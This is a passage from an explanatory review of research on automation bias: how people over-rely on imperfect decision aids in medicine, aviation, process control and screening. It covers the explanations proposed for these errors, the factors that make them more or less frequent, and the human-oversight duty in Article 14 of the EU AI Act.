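Electronic prescribing is outside the four kinds of work, but it can be studied with such a control. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports a simulation in which 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed drugs for nine patients, with decision support that was correct, incorrect or absent. Logs from a simulation of this kind show that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the support was wrong than when they had none. Those who spent less of their time viewing the references made more omission and commission errors. The comparison shows that an aid reduced checking, which could only be inferred from an error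 rate.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed newer systems in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* because the earlier reviews had dealt with traditional computer aids. They selected 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. The average was 565 per study, compared with a few dozen in most of the experiments above. Three of their four database searches required the word "professional", and they treated automation bias and complacency as the same thing. They found that explanations of an AI system's output can make it more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate.

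In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no reader judged the mammograms without suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore seems too generous when it calls the experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in clinical work and praises its internal validity because it compared each reader with himself or herself.

### Small samples and unpublished results

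With so few participants, even the differences measured against a baseline are imprecise. The 36 points in Manzey's experiment come from 18 errors among 42 aided students and one among 14 unaided. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 52 points. Two more errors in the unaided group would have cut the difference to 21 points.

Small samples and selective publication together can inflate an effect. Suppose journals tend to accept experiments with statistically significant results. With groups of 42 and 14 students and a single error in the smaller group, the difference in error rates has to reach nearly 29 percentage points to be significant by an ordinary test. If the true effect were 15 points, most such experiments would fall short, and the published ones would show at least about twice the true effect. Nobody has shown that this happened here,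 but the possibility is a reason to expect larger experiments to find smaller effects.

Romeo and Conti's selection would not correct for it, because they left out preprints, conference proceedings and theses, where researchers often put results that journals would not publish. This was reasonable, since peer review filters out some bad work, but it may also have excluded experiments in which people noticed the aid's mistakes.

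Researchers in this field publish null results. The British CAD trial found no average effect, Lehman and colleagues found no overall difference in hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and Marchand and colleagues concluded that automation bias was absent in their experiment. But none of these is a small experiment that planted errors in an aid and found that people caught them, which is the kind of result most likely to go unpublished.

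The rows of the table are also less independent than they look. One laboratory produced all the AutoCAMS results. Mosier and Skitka worked together on the early flight research. Alberdi's aided readers had all taken part in the earlier British trial. The agreement between different kinds of work is therefore more reassuring than the number of rows, because the groups studying them used different tasks and participants.

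### Whether the pattern holds for present AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. The breast-screening experiments with AI are consistent with this conclusion, and a few studies now test it in other fields.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied software that marks possible aneurysms on brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and bleed dangerously. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. They had the software for half of the scans in each session, so a general change between sessions could not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. By contrast, in the studies by Taib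 and by Al-Bazzaz, the session with AI always came second. The radiologists first saw five correct findings, to build their trust, and were told to look at the software's marks before the original images.

Ten of the scans contained a false AI finding. For each artery segment, readers chose one of four ratings, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The table shows how they rated the segments that the software wrongly marked, with 30 ratings per group in each condition.

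| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended without AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false marks strongly affected the three readers with at most a year of neuroradiology experience but not the three specialists. Three specialists are too few to show that expertise protects readers in general.

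A reader who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" has lost confidence but may still reach the right verdict. When only verdicts are counted, the inexperienced readers correctly cleared 81 per cent of the patients without the software and 66 per cent with it, a drop that was not statistically significant. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without the software and 100 per cent with it. Across all nine readers, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88 to 97 per cent with the software, the share of patients correctly cleared stayed at 79 per cent, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

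The set was built to test false findings, so it provides little evidence about omission errors. The readers' comments suggest how these errors might arise. Many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to find nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A scan ordered for that reason would look like a commission error in the data, but it would not be automation bias in the sense used here, because the radiologist has weighed the evidence and reached the right conclusion. Experiments on paper-like tasks, where nobody can sue, would miss this kind of deference, and training people to check more carefully would not fix it.

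False findings would also make up a larger share of the marks in practice, because only about 2 per cent of people have an aneurysm, by Kim and colleagues' estimate.

Unlike all these systems, language models give advice in prose and can include arguments for it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. Random assignment makes the trial a better basis for a causal claim than the comparisons of separately recruited readers in the older CAD research. The trial suggests the pattern extends to language models, but it does not show whether they make the bias worse.

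*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. A test would have to give two groups of physicians the same wrong diagnosis, one as a bare label and the other with a paragraph of reasoning, and compare both with physicians who had no aid. The reasoning could make physicians more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, or less likely, since it also gives a careful physician something to check.

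## Attention, trust and rational reliance as explanations

An error rate shows that a wrong or silent aid misled people, but not how. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may never have looked at the other indicators, may have looked without noticing that they were normal, or may have decided that the warning was stronger evidence. Researchers have explained these errors by how people divide their attention, by what they believe about machines, and by the time and effort it takes to check an aid that is nearly always right.

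### The integrated model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined the research on complacency and automation bias in one model. The model starts with a tendency to over-rely on a particular system, which they call complacency potential. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes to technology and confidence in their own ability, the system's reliability and consistency, and circumstances such as other tasks and tiredness. A pilot may therefore watch a new autopilot closely but barely glance at the gauges that a warning panel monitors after using that panel for years.

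When another task needs attention, people shift it away from the evidence that the aid seems to cover. Researchers can observe some of this shift, for example when an operator stops opening certain readings. They cannot observe the rest, because people can look at a gauge while thinking about something else.

The person then loses awareness of the system's true state. An operator might not know, for example, whether the nitrogen is flowing. This leads to an error only if the aid fails, because while the aid is right the operator does what a fully informed person would have done, but faster.

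The model also contains two feedback loops. In one, paying less attention to a reliable aid has no bad consequences and frees time for other work, so the person pays it even less attention. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a similar process without an automated aid. In May 2015, a team of British track workers had a near miss with a train near Doncaster. Earlier that day they had walked back along the line without having it closed to trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

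In the other loop, a failure makes people careful again, because someone who has caught the aid in an error trusts it less and looks at more of the evidence. This happens only if the person finds out about the error. In the AutoCAMS simulation, the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair, so the operator knows within a minute or so. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI didn't flag may learn of it two years later or never.

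The process-control experiments give stronger support to the idea that an aid's failures make people more careful than to the idea that its successes make them less careful. An early wrong diagnosis cut later errors to about a quarter, but students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the critical wrong one no more often than students who had seen five.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace commission errors to three sources. People may not look at the contrary evidence, may look without taking it in, or may take it in and discount it. In two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported together, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Thirteen had skipped at least one necessary reading. Fifteen had opened all the necessary readings but apparently did not take them in, and one knew of the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Attention explains the first 28 cases reasonably well,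 but not the last, because that student had the evidence and misjudged it.

Because so many factors influence the initial tendency, the model can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Its prediction about timing is easier to test. Attention should fall before the aid fails, and the people whose attention has fallen furthest should make the errors. Bahner's experiment fits this prediction, since the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had been checking less while the aid was still right.

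Monitoring might also decline without any change in what people think of the aid. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, a network of simple connected units, that reproduces several standard findings. These include the decline in monitoring and the effect of occasionally handing the task back to the person. The network has no opinions about machines, so trust may not be necessary for the decline. But reproducing known findings is easier than predicting new ones.

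### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Mosier and Skitka originally proposed that people follow an aid to save mental effort. If so, people should check less when checking takes more work, and the students in Manzey's experiment did, though only slightly. People can follow an aid to save effort without thinking highly of it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that Wickens and Dixon argue operators often know an aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it anyway, to keep their mental resources for other tasks.

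Skitka's results only partly fit the effort explanation. Students with the automated aid did not report less effort than those without it, and they did no better on the joystick task, where any effort they saved should have gone. They may have used less effort without noticing.

Another explanation is that people credit machines with superior ability. If so, they should follow an aid most when they rate it far above themselves, and follow the same advice less when it comes from a person. Consistent with the first prediction, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated the system far above themselves, and wrong suggestions drew them furthest from the correct category. But the French aircrew preferred the human controller when both sources had the same stated reliability, which does not fit the second prediction.

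Skitka's students are harder to explain this way. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, in which people misjudge how good the automated and manual options are, from action errors, in which they knowingly choose the worse option. Dratsch's beginners seem to have made appraisal errors, because they overrated the system. Skitka's students seem more likely to have made action errors, unless they thought the few extra correct answers were not worth the trouble of checking.

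The third explanation treats the aid as a colleague. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) combines cognitive, social and motivational processes. The cognitive process is the mental shortcut of following the aid. The social process is trust, which depends on how people compare the aid's reliability with their own. The motivational process comes from research on teams, whose members often work less hard than they would alone because nobody can tell who contributed what, or because others seem to be handling the job.

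If people share responsibility with an aid in this way, those who feel their own checking isn't needed should check less, even if they don't think the aid is better than they are. Skitka's questionnaire points in this direction, since students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. But someone who barely looked at the gauges may well explain this afterwards by saying that watching them was the aid's job.

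A direct test would hold the aid's accuracy constant and change only who is accountable for the result. People who rely on the aid to save effort or because they overrate it should respond less to that change than people who have handed it part of their responsibility. The test would be imperfect, because being accountable for mistakes also gives people a reason to make more effort.

### What a mark does to a search

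In image search, an aid can make people miss a target by changing how they search or how they judge what they see. A mark may capture attention, so that the reader studies the marked area and neglects the rest. The reader may also stop searching too early, either after finding something in the marked area or because the absence of marks suggests that there is nothing to find. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues add that the aid may raise the reader's threshold, so that even with an unchanged search the reader demands stronger evidence before acting on a feature the software has not marked.

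| Mechanism | Where and how long people look | Where the extra misses should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention captured by a mark | More at the mark, less elsewhere | Images with a misplaced mark |
| Search stopped too early | Less in total | Images with no mark, or with a mark already examined |
| Raised threshold | No change | Doubtful targets without a mark |

Attention capture does not explain the 2004 experiment on British film readers well. If misplaced marks had been the main cause, detection should have fallen more on the films that had them, but it fell more on the films with no mark. Kunar's volunteers also missed more cancers when no box appeared, at least when they were looking for one particular cancer. Capture better explains the results in luggage screening, where screeners missed more knives when frames were in the wrong place, and in Drew's letter search.

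Taib's experiment suggests that readers required stronger evidence to recall a woman when they used the AI, rather than shortening their search. Their eye movements hardly changed, but they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. The order of the sessions could have caused part of this drop in recalls.

A reader can do worse with an aid without relying on it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues point out that software tuned to mark more cancers usually also places more false marks, and that radiologists try to explain why each false mark is there. This takes time and concentration away from the search, so they may miss a cancer even when the software has marked it correctly. That could explain why the best British readers did worse on some correctly marked cancers. The researchers also found that readers who reported mistrusting the software could still make the errors associated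 with over-reliance, which is hard to explain if complacency causes those errors.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. In a passage from 2000 that Aerossurance quotes, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. They argue that because nobody can watch everything at once, a person who divides attention among many instruments in the best possible way will seldom look at one that almost never fails, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. To show complacency, researchers would therefore have to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy required, not just that the person missed a failure.

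A simple rule expresses the trade-off. Let r be the aid's reliability, meaning the chance that its output is right, L the loss from an undetected error, and C the cost of checking, measured in the same units as L. Checking pays when

(1 − r) × L > C

Suppose a control-room aid gives the right diagnosis 98 per cent of the time. A full check takes the operator 20 seconds, and a wrong repair wastes 600 seconds. Without checking, the operator loses an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds per diagnosis, which is less than the 20 seconds a check takes.

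Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time and checking each diagnosis takes 20 seconds. If a wrong repair wastes less than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, an operator saves time on average by never checking. That operator will follow every wrong diagnosis, and so would have a commission error rate of 100 per cent in an experiment with one planted error. If a wrong repair wasted an hour, the expected loss from not checking would be 72 seconds per diagnosis, and the operator should check every time.

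The rule assumes that a check always exposes an error and that the operator knows r and L, but people can get these values wrong in different ways. Aerossurance reports a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist, to replace the term "complacency" with the perception and tolerance of risk. In the rule, someone who fails to see a risk overestimates r, while someone who sees it correctly and accepts it cares less than others about L. More information about the aid's failures would help only the person who fails to see the risk.

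When an aid gives no alert, the chance that a target is present anyway replaces 1 − r. In the earlier example of British screening, 1 in 347 women without a mark had cancer. At 30 seconds per examination, reading all of these films would take just under three hours for each cancer present. Few people would think that too long, so the rarity of cancer among unmarked films does not justify a careless search, but it can justify not recalling a woman for a doubtful feature, because a recall burdens a woman who is probably healthy.

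### The reply from logged checks

Moray and Inagaki's objection is hardest to answer when researchers infer poor checking from a missed failure. Bahner's verification scores avoid that inference because they measured checking before anything went wrong. By the standard used in those scores, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis were already checking too little.

The standard is demanding because it requires a full check of every diagnosis and ignores the time checking takes. The rule gives a different answer. In the experiment with three kinds of aid, the aid was wrong on one fault in 19, and a wrong repair added at least 60 seconds of manual work. At 60 seconds, skipping the check lost an average of about 3 seconds per fault (60 / 19), which is too little time to open and read up to four values. If a full check took 10 seconds, a wrong repair would have to add more than 190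 seconds to make checking worthwhile.

Judged by time alone, these students, who opened nearly all the necessary readings, were checking too much. But a wrong repair also left the capsule's air supply at risk for longer, and the experimenters had told the students to check. The verification score therefore measures whether students checked as thoroughly as the researchers asked, not whether they checked less than was sensible.

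The students who opened all the readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis are better evidence against the objection. They spent time checking and got no benefit from it, which cannot be the best strategy however reliable the automation is. They may have clicked through the readings because the instructions required it and saved themselves the effort of thinking about them, but an ideal checker would not save effort that way.

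The effect of an early failure fits rational reliance as well as it fits the feedback loop. Someone who starts with no opinion about an aid and sees m errors in n outputs can estimate the chance that the next output is wrong as (m + 1) / (n + 2). This is 1/7, or 14 per cent, after five correct diagnoses and 4.5 per cent after 20. If a failure comes before those correct diagnoses, the estimates rise to 25 and 8.7 per cent. A rational student who had met a failure would check more, as Reichenbach's students did. A rational student would also check less after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but there is no sign of this in the errors.

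Moray and Inagaki's demand for a best strategy led researchers to try to calculate one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. In data from an earlier experiment, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored at a higher cost than necessary. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas the loop from uneventful use to carelessness would have made it less efficient.

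The best strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was. This can happen if missing a failure is so serious that checking is worthwhile at every level of reliability tested. Checking a more reliable system less often would then be a mistake, although it seems sensible.

The eye-tracking experiment *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) does not fit several of the explanations well. Its 96 participants watched three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. If every failure did equal harm, leaving the worst display unchecked would do six times as much harm as leaving the best one unchecked, yet participants spread their attention about equally over all three. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several displays trust or distrust the system as a whole by default. This conflicts with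 the idea that automation bias is tied to one particular aid. Equal attention could be the best strategy if all three displays needed close watching, but participants were probably not watching closely enough, since they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

### The explanations in each kind of work

For process control, the data support the attention explanation best. The logs show that some students skipped readings, and the recall test suggests that others opened readings without taking them in. Rational reliance could account for many of the skipped readings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pay students for each second saved, charge them for each wrong repair, and vary the charge. Rational students would check more as the charge rose and stop checking when it fell below the break-even point. Students whose attention had lapsed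 would miss contradictions even when the charge was high.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compared wrong advice with missing advice when automation fails for the first time. A person who has stopped monitoring should struggle with both failures, while someone who monitors well but defers to a stated diagnosis should struggle only with the wrong advice.

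The omission errors in Skitka's flight tasks fit the explanation that people with an aid paid less attention, because students who did the same joystick task without one found nearly all the unannounced events. The false fire warning is harder to explain. The pilots' answers afterwards count against rational reliance, since they said that one message was too little evidence for a shutdown. We can't tell from their memories whether they looked at the other indicators before acting, but an eye tracker could record this. An experimenter could have another crew member report the fire to half of the pilots instead, to test whether pilots give the machine special authority.

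Explanations based on the authority of machines fit luggage screening worst, because screeners dismiss many correct alarms. Their tendency to pass bags that trigger no alarm looks like rational reliance, as Huegli and colleagues argue, but a missed bomb could do so much harm that even a tiny chance of one can justify a full search. To learn whether misplaced frames make screeners stop searching for knives too early, researchers would need to test an unaided group on the same images and record whether each screener's gaze reached the knife.

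In mammography, the evidence suggests that automation bias arises mainly in readers' judgement. Experienced readers seem to look at much of the image as before but demand more evidence when the software marks nothing, while beginners also overestimate the system's ability. Eye tracking could test this for each missed cancer. If the reader never looked at the cancer, the search failed. If the reader looked at it for some time and still cleared the woman, the judgement failed. Having the reader read the same films without the aid would then show whether the aid had changed that judgement.

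## What makes the errors more or less frequent

### Being answerable for the result

If people make these errors because they hand part of their responsibility to the aid, holding them accountable for the result should reduce the errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) with 181 students, who flew simulated flights with a fallible monitoring aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those not held accountable for anything. Holding students accountable for speed did not reduce errors.

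The result for speed matters outside the laboratory because employers often measure speed. A clinic that counts how many mammograms a radiologist reads in an hour holds the radiologist accountable for speed, and this experiment gives no reason to expect fewer errors as a result.

The experiment does not prove that the other students had left responsibility to the aid, since accountability could also have made people try harder. The researchers concluded that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors came partly from ignoring information and partly from believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

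In the experiment with the false engine fire, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tried to make some of their 25 professional pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect. Airline pilots are already accountable for their flights, so a reminder from an experimenter may add little, and a sample of 25 is too small to detect a modest effect.

Mosier and colleagues reported that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable without being prompted checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But people may describe themselves as accountable because they check carefully, so this pattern doesn't show that an airline could make pilots more careful by instilling a sense of accountability.

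### A second person

Cockpits usually have two pilots, and the second ought to catch some of what the first misses. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events. Two people who each missed 31 per cent and watched independently would both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. But the pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who flew alone.

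The multiplication problems probably took up much of the co-pilots' attention. Skitka also points to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) tested 48 professional pilots and found that the bias persisted in crews. Like the solo pilots, crews "remembered" signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown, so talking to a colleague did not correct the false memory.

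### Briefings and reminders

Skitka varied the instructions in the same student experiment. The experimenters told some students only that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must check every instruction the aid gave. A third group also had to check, and the experimenters explained omission and commission errors to them, how people come to over-rely on aids, and how to avoid it.

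| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, plus a briefing on automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The briefing cut commission errors by about a third. The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and no version of the participants' instructions affected omission errors. Perhaps a briefing helps more with commission errors because a wrong instruction from the aid gives people something to check, while an event that the aid fails to announce gives them no cue. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the experiment, reports the same difference between the two kinds of error.

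Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. It had no effect, probably because it appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so the students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

The evidence that the briefing helped is weaker than the NASA report suggests. The report gives an F ratio of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Its own averages and standard deviations imply a ratio of about 3.8, which is still statistically significant, but only moderately so.

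Mosier found no such benefit with professional crews: neither a briefing on automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how well it had flown a comparison leg and how important the event was. Pilots may already know that automation can fail and so have learned nothing new from the briefing, or the students' improvement may have been partly luck. Either way, an airline has little reason to expect much from a briefing alone. Training in which the aid actually fails worked better in the AutoCAMS experiments, although it protected students only against the kind of failure they had experienced.

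### Recommending an action or only showing information

Inaccurate icing displays did more harm when they gave pilots instructions than when they only showed where the ice was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*. Their 18 participants had to decide quickly which military unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only supplied information, and three others recommended a choice in different ways.

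Accuracy fell from 89 to 70 per cent when the advice was wrong. When the aids were more reliable overall, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids were less reliable, this difference disappeared, probably because participants had learned to doubt all of them.

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. The more of the work the automation took over, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they coped when it failed. They were most likely to cope worse once the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

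The AutoCAMS experiment with three aids does not fit the meta-analysis well. Students who got a diagnosis and a list of actions followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as students who got only the diagnosis, although the list crosses the boundary between diagnosing and recommending actions. But those groups were small, and the meta-analysis covers more than commission errors, including how well people take over a task when the automation stops doing it. A more automated aid could make people worse at taking over without making them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

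An aid that only shows information leaves more work to the person, so routine work is slower or less accurate, but performance drops less when the aid is wrong. Where aids are reliable and errors do little harm, one that does more of the work can be the better choice.

### Showing how sure the aid is

Most aids present doubtful and well-supported conclusions in the same way. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an alternative with 30 instructor pilots, each of whom flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current judgement.

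Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

An example with invented figures shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that an aid is right on 70 per cent of approaches, and that pilots without it also choose the right response on 70 per cent. Following the aid every time gains them nothing. But suppose the aid is right on 95 per cent of the half of approaches where its confidence is high, and on 45 per cent of the rest. Pilots who follow it only when its confidence is high, and otherwise use their own judgement, will be right on 82.5 per cent:

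0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5

This assumes that the pilots' own judgement is equally good on both halves, which is optimistic, since the approaches the aid gets wrong may also be harder for pilots to judge. It also requires the displayed confidence to be lower when the aid is wrong. If the aid displays high confidence when it is wrong, it will mislead people more than an aid that displays no confidence level.

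### A ten-second countdown

Time pressure ought to make people rely more on an aid, since checking it takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this with 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

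The experiment measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A reliance of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. The example above would therefore make a sample that seemed unfit for the test seem fit. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

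| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Time pressure increased reliance by a small but statistically significant amount. It did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which was about 7 per cent in both conditions. The overturned judgements were further from the truth under time pressure, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance.

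The 7 per cent is a share of all judgements made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals would have happened without AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers. Nobody judged the images twice unaided, so the number of reversals caused by the AI is unknown.

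The AI's advice improved pathologists' estimates on average, but at the threshold it changed 38 judgements from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Average error can fall while the decisions based on the estimates get worse, if many of the mistakes are near the cut-off.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the influence of the AI's figure as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. A reliance of about 0.5 can be rational, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than using either alone. The better evidence of bias is that the AI's estimate still influenced pathologists, though less, when it was worse than their own.

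A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a full tray of slides, which lets people spend longer on a difficult case. Other research the paper reviews found that people relied on automation less under time pressure in some tasks and more in others.

### A night without sleep

Tired students relied less on the aid than rested ones in an experiment by the Berlin laboratory behind the AutoCAMS experiments. Each of the 32 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system twice, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which took place during the day for half of the students and at night for the other half.

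Seven of 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis by day, compared with 1 of 16 at night. Across the session, the tired students at night also checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

The students apparently knew they were impaired and compensated for it. As a result, they reported more effort and responded more slowly to the icon they had to click. In the last block, without the aid, those who had used its most automated version had much more trouble managing faults by hand at night than by day.

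The groups are small, but the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear how widely the finding applies. These students had been awake for one night, had little else to do, and had been explicitly warned to check the aid. A nurse in the middle of a week of night shifts may no longer notice how tired she is, and may have no time for extra checking.

In the daytime AutoCAMS session, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and their checking declined over the session. The nine who caught it had opened 94.9 per cent. Skipped readings explain more of the errors in this group than in the 2012 experiments, in which many students opened everything and still missed the contradiction.

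### Skill and special training

People who are better at a task have more knowledge to weigh against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues had 133 nurses and 77 physicians judge photographs of chronic wounds for maceration, in which moisture softens the surrounding skin. The participants judged six images without help and then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. Nobody had told them that the AI could make mistakes.

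Participants without certified training in wound care agreed with 46 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 29 per cent for those with it. After adjustment for profession, skill and other factors, the gap was 12.5 percentage points. People who had done better on the six unaided images also agreed with wrong advice less often, people who thought the system more useful agreed with it more often, and age made no difference.

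Part of the effect of skill comes from how the study measured agreement with the AI. Participants could choose one of two answers or say they were not sure, which counted as half an agreement. When the AI was wrong, anyone who chose the wrong answer counted as agreeing with it, even if they had ignored it. Less skilled people misjudge more images without the AI, so they would agree with its wrong recommendations more often anyway. To find out how much the AI added, Kücking and colleagues would have needed unaided judgements of the images that carried wrong recommendations, for instance from a second group.

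*Stuck on Suggestions* found a similar pattern using a measure that does account for people's own first answers. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience. It also fell slightly as people's confidence in their unaided estimates increased, but it rose with their confidence in the estimates they made with the AI's help. Experience seems to protect specialists from wrong advice, as it did for the radiologists given wrong BI-RADS categories, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice.

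Years of practice with the aid are different from skill at the task. Mosier's more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. A hospital's staff might therefore make fewer errors as they get better at reading images but more as they get used to software that is nearly always right, and both changes can happen in the same person at once.

### Judging first, and asking for reasons

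One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI system to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

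Judging first therefore made people hold on to their own view without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This helps when the AI is worse than the person and does harm when it is better. Even when the advice is wrong, judging first does not always protect people, since Pesapane's radiologists followed wrong categories almost as often after a first judgement as before one. It may help most with omission errors, because a reader who has to answer alone must search the whole image first. However, British mammogram readers still found fewer unmarked cancers when they followed that order.

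Explanations should help if they let people check the advice more quickly. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, 73 per cent of their diagnoses were right. An AI system with a deliberately built-in bias lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind the system's conclusions reduced the drop to 9.1 points, but the difference was not significant.

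This experiment deserves more weight than Pesapane's, in which heatmaps seemed to help, because it was larger and assigned people at random. Its result also fits what Romeo and Conti concluded about explanations. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the system's output, but a clinician still has to judge whether what appears there justifies the diagnosis, which is most of the work of checking.

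### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

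These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Aircraft and airport security equipment fall largely outside Article 14 because they come under separate aviation rules.

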